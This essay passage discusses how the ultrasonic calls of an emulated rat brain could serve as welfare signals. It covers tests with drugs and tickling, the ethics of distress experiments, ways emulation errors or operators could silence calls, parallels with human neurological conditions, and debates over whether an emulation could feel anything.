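The next tests would use drugs and brain stimulation. A simulated dose of amphetamine should increase 50-kHz calls, and simulated current in the ventral tegmental area should make the emulation both call and press a virtual bar. The exceptions would be even more informative, such as the drop in calling after morphine and the rats that kept working for stimulation of their dopamine neurons after they had stopped calling. A crude model in which reward triggers calls would get both wrong, so an emulation that reproduced them without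 anyone having built them in would be much more convincing.

Researchers could also run an emulation twice from the same saved state, once with tickling and once with a still hand, which is impossible with live rats. They could hold sniffing and running at the same rate in both runs to see whether the difference in calling remained.

But running the same emulation again doesn't add another rat to the sample. In the earlier formula for the number of independent calls, identical copies have r = 1, which leaves N/m. If researchers ran emulations of five rats 200 times each, they would have 1,000 runs but only about five independent results from which to draw conclusions about rats in general.

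### The cost of testing for distress

To show that long calls mark a bad state in an emulation, researchers would have to put it in one. By Sandberg's principle, shocking an emulated rat is as wrong as shocking a live one. If the emulation can't suffer, the test is harmless, but its result may also be of little use, because there may be no welfare to monitor.

Copying the emulation makes it easy to increase the harm without noticing. Twenty runs of a ten-shock session deliver 200 shocks, and deleting the runs afterwards would not undo whatever the copies had felt. The shuffled versions might also have bad states of their own, which nobody would know how to recognise.

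Researchers could avoid some of this by starting with tickling and food, and going on to threats only if the positive half of the test worked. They could stop at the first long calls, which typically begin with the first shock. They would then not learn whether the emulation also produces the 44-kHz calls that come later, but that seems acceptable. They could also leave out pain signals and use only the expectation of danger, which is enough to make live rats call.

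### How the commands could mislead

#### A missing body, missing chemistry and no company

Animals control some behaviour through local loops between the nervous system and the body, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes in flies. Rat calls depend on such feedback because they depend on breathing, and signals from the lungs and blood help set when a rat breathes in. Without these signals, an emulated rat might take breaths of the wrong length, which could shorten its alarm calls or prevent the fast sniffing that 50-kHz calls require.

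Missing neuromodulators are probably a worse problem, since both kinds of call seem to depend on them. Eon Systems acknowledges that its simulated fly mostly lacks hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger. A rat model with the same gaps might respond to touch but have no lasting good or bad state. Its calls would then be reflexes that resemble signs of affect.

Single rats mostly stayed silent when they met a cat, so even a perfect emulation could be terrified in an empty virtual cage and still send no commands to its larynx. A companion would help, but if it were also an emulation, researchers would have a second animal's welfare to consider. A simple animated rat that played recorded calls might be enough, and would be worth trying first.

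#### Errors that affect calls and state differently

Some errors in an emulation will change its calls without changing its emotional state. Park and colleagues altered a small group of brainstem neurons in mice, which left some unable to call and made others call when alone. A modelling error in that region could have either effect.

The fly models show that such errors are likely. Before Muñoz Arias edited the female network, about 7,900 of its neurons kept themselves active without any input. When he shuffled only the number of synapses in each connection, some versions signalled take-off with no threat present. A similar fault in a rat model might produce constant alarm calls. The fault could be a harmless one in the output or part of a seizure-like disturbance of the whole brain, and the calls alone would not show which.

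#### Operators with an interest in silence

The people who run an emulation can also change its output. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system can alter the emulation's mental states. Silencing its calls would be even easier. Cutting a few connections near the larynx would leave the emulated rat unable to call, however bad its state.

Selection could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Developers will probably build many imperfect versions and keep the ones that work best, and Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations as a separate ethical problem. If developers also prefer versions that don't set off alarms, they will select for silence. If 100 emulated males were all frightened and as likely to stay silent as live males during fear conditioning, about 25 would give no calls. A developer who kept only those 25 would detect no calls,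 even though all of them were frightened.

An outside inspector could guard against this by keeping a record of every version, including discarded ones, and testing whether each can still call when tickled. The law probably would not require this. Chomanski notes that the United States' Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and extending the Act to emulations might exclude emulations of those animals too.

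Fast emulations are harder to monitor. If an emulation runs at 100 times normal speed, a technician who takes one minute to respond to an alarm leaves the rat in distress for 100 minutes of model time, and a weekend without checks lasts 200 days. The monitoring software would have to pause the emulation automatically.

### When people's expression and feeling separate

People have no pair of calls that indicates positive and negative feeling as simply as the rat's does. They laugh when amused, nervous or tickled against their will, and cry from grief or joy. They can also suppress or fake both. But an emulated person could speak, and Sandberg told Live Science that we might one day ask one whether it was in pain. Speech is also motor output, but it works as a measure because people can use it to describe their feelings.

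Some neurological conditions separate expression from feeling even more sharply. People with pathological laughing and crying, which can follow a stroke or accompany multiple sclerosis or motor neurone disease, have fits of laughter or tears that don't match their mood, and some laugh when they are sad. An observer who judged their mood from this output would often be wrong, and we know this only because the patients can tell us.

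People with locked-in syndrome have feelings but can barely express them. Damage to the brainstem, usually at the front of the pons, leaves them awake and aware but unable to speak or move, except in most cases to blink and move their eyes up and down. A visitor who concluded from their silence that they felt nothing, or who assumed they were constantly miserable, would often be wrong. When Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with long-term locked-in syndrome in 2011, 47 of 65 said they were happy.

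Errors in an emulation could produce counterparts of both conditions by adding motor commands or blocking them. But a locked-in person still forms the intention to move, and some paralysed people can communicate through electrodes that pick up activity in the motor cortex. It therefore makes sense to read an emulated rat's signals in the periaqueductal gray as well as at the larynx. If the periaqueductal gray shows the pattern that normally precedes an alarm call but the motor neurons are silent, something is blocking the output.

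### Reading the emulated brain directly

Anyone who can read an emulation's motor neurons can also read all its other neurons, so using calls may seem pointless. A direct reading would work even when the rat was silent, asleep or alone, or when the connections to its larynx were cut.

No known pattern of brain activity measures how good or bad a rat's state is. Even dopamine, an obvious candidate, does not reliably rise and fall with calling in live rats. To find such a pattern, researchers would have to compare many good states with many bad ones, and they would need other evidence to decide which were which. Much of that evidence already exists for calls.

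Direct readings of neural activity are better than motor output for checking an emulation's fidelity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether Eon's fly model showed the bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a live fly turns. In an emulated rat, researchers could check whether cells in the touch cortex respond to tickling and anxiety as they do in live rats.

The two methods can check each other only if they are independent. If researchers trained the direct reading to predict calls, it would agree with the calls even if these had nothing to do with affect. It would be better to train it on what emulated rats choose, and to leave calls out. Disagreements would then show where to look:

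| Calls | Direct reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Long calls | Bad state | Pause the emulation and find the cause |
| Long calls | No bad state | A brainstem error, or a male that has just mated |
| 50-kHz calls | Bad state | A lost companion, a fight, or a mistake in decoding |
| None | Bad state | Whether the emulation can call and has company |
| None | No bad state | Whether the direct reading has worked in this situation before |

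The calls would be most useful before anyone had a reliable way to read feelings directly. Later they might serve mainly as an inexpensive alarm and as a check on whoever controlled the more complicated direct method.

### Valence and whether the emulation feels anything

If the commands reliably showed which states an emulated rat would seek or avoid, they would be a measure of valence in Paul and Mendl's sense, which does not require consciousness. It would still be an open question whether the emulation had any conscious experience.

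Those who think an emulation could be conscious argue that experience depends on how a system works, not on its material. Chomanski sets out one such argument, by Tyler Bancroft. It holds that consciousness is a product of brain cells, which are physical systems that mathematics can describe to any desired precision. A computer could therefore reproduce the brain's activity, and we should take seriously the possibility that it would be conscious. A critic can object that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. One reply is that a mind may be more like a calculation, which is just as real on a computer as on paper.

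In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts the philosophical theories behind emulation. He raises the possibility that consciousness depends on the particular way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If it does, copying the pattern of connections and spikes would not reproduce consciousness. The emulated rat could still send the right commands to its larynx, so no one could detect the loss from its calls.

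The limit is clearer in the forum post about the screaming simulation, which describes a hypothetical case where every step of an emulation's run is saved and later loaded from disk in order. The replay goes through the same states and would yield the same calls, so a decoder would give the same answer for the replay as for the original run. Several people in the discussion thought that any suffering happened in the original run and that the replay added none, while others were unsure.

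People also disagree about whether welfare depends on experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, quotes respondents confident that it does. Others thought a system might have welfare without feeling anything, for example because welfare is more than pleasure and pain. On that view, a command that reliably marked what the emulation was trying to escape would matter morally even if nobody could show that the emulation suffered.

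Sandberg's suggestion that we build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious might not settle the matter either. A faithful copy of a person would say it was conscious because the person would have said so, and someone who shares Mandelbaum's doubts would expect the same answer from a copy that felt nothing.
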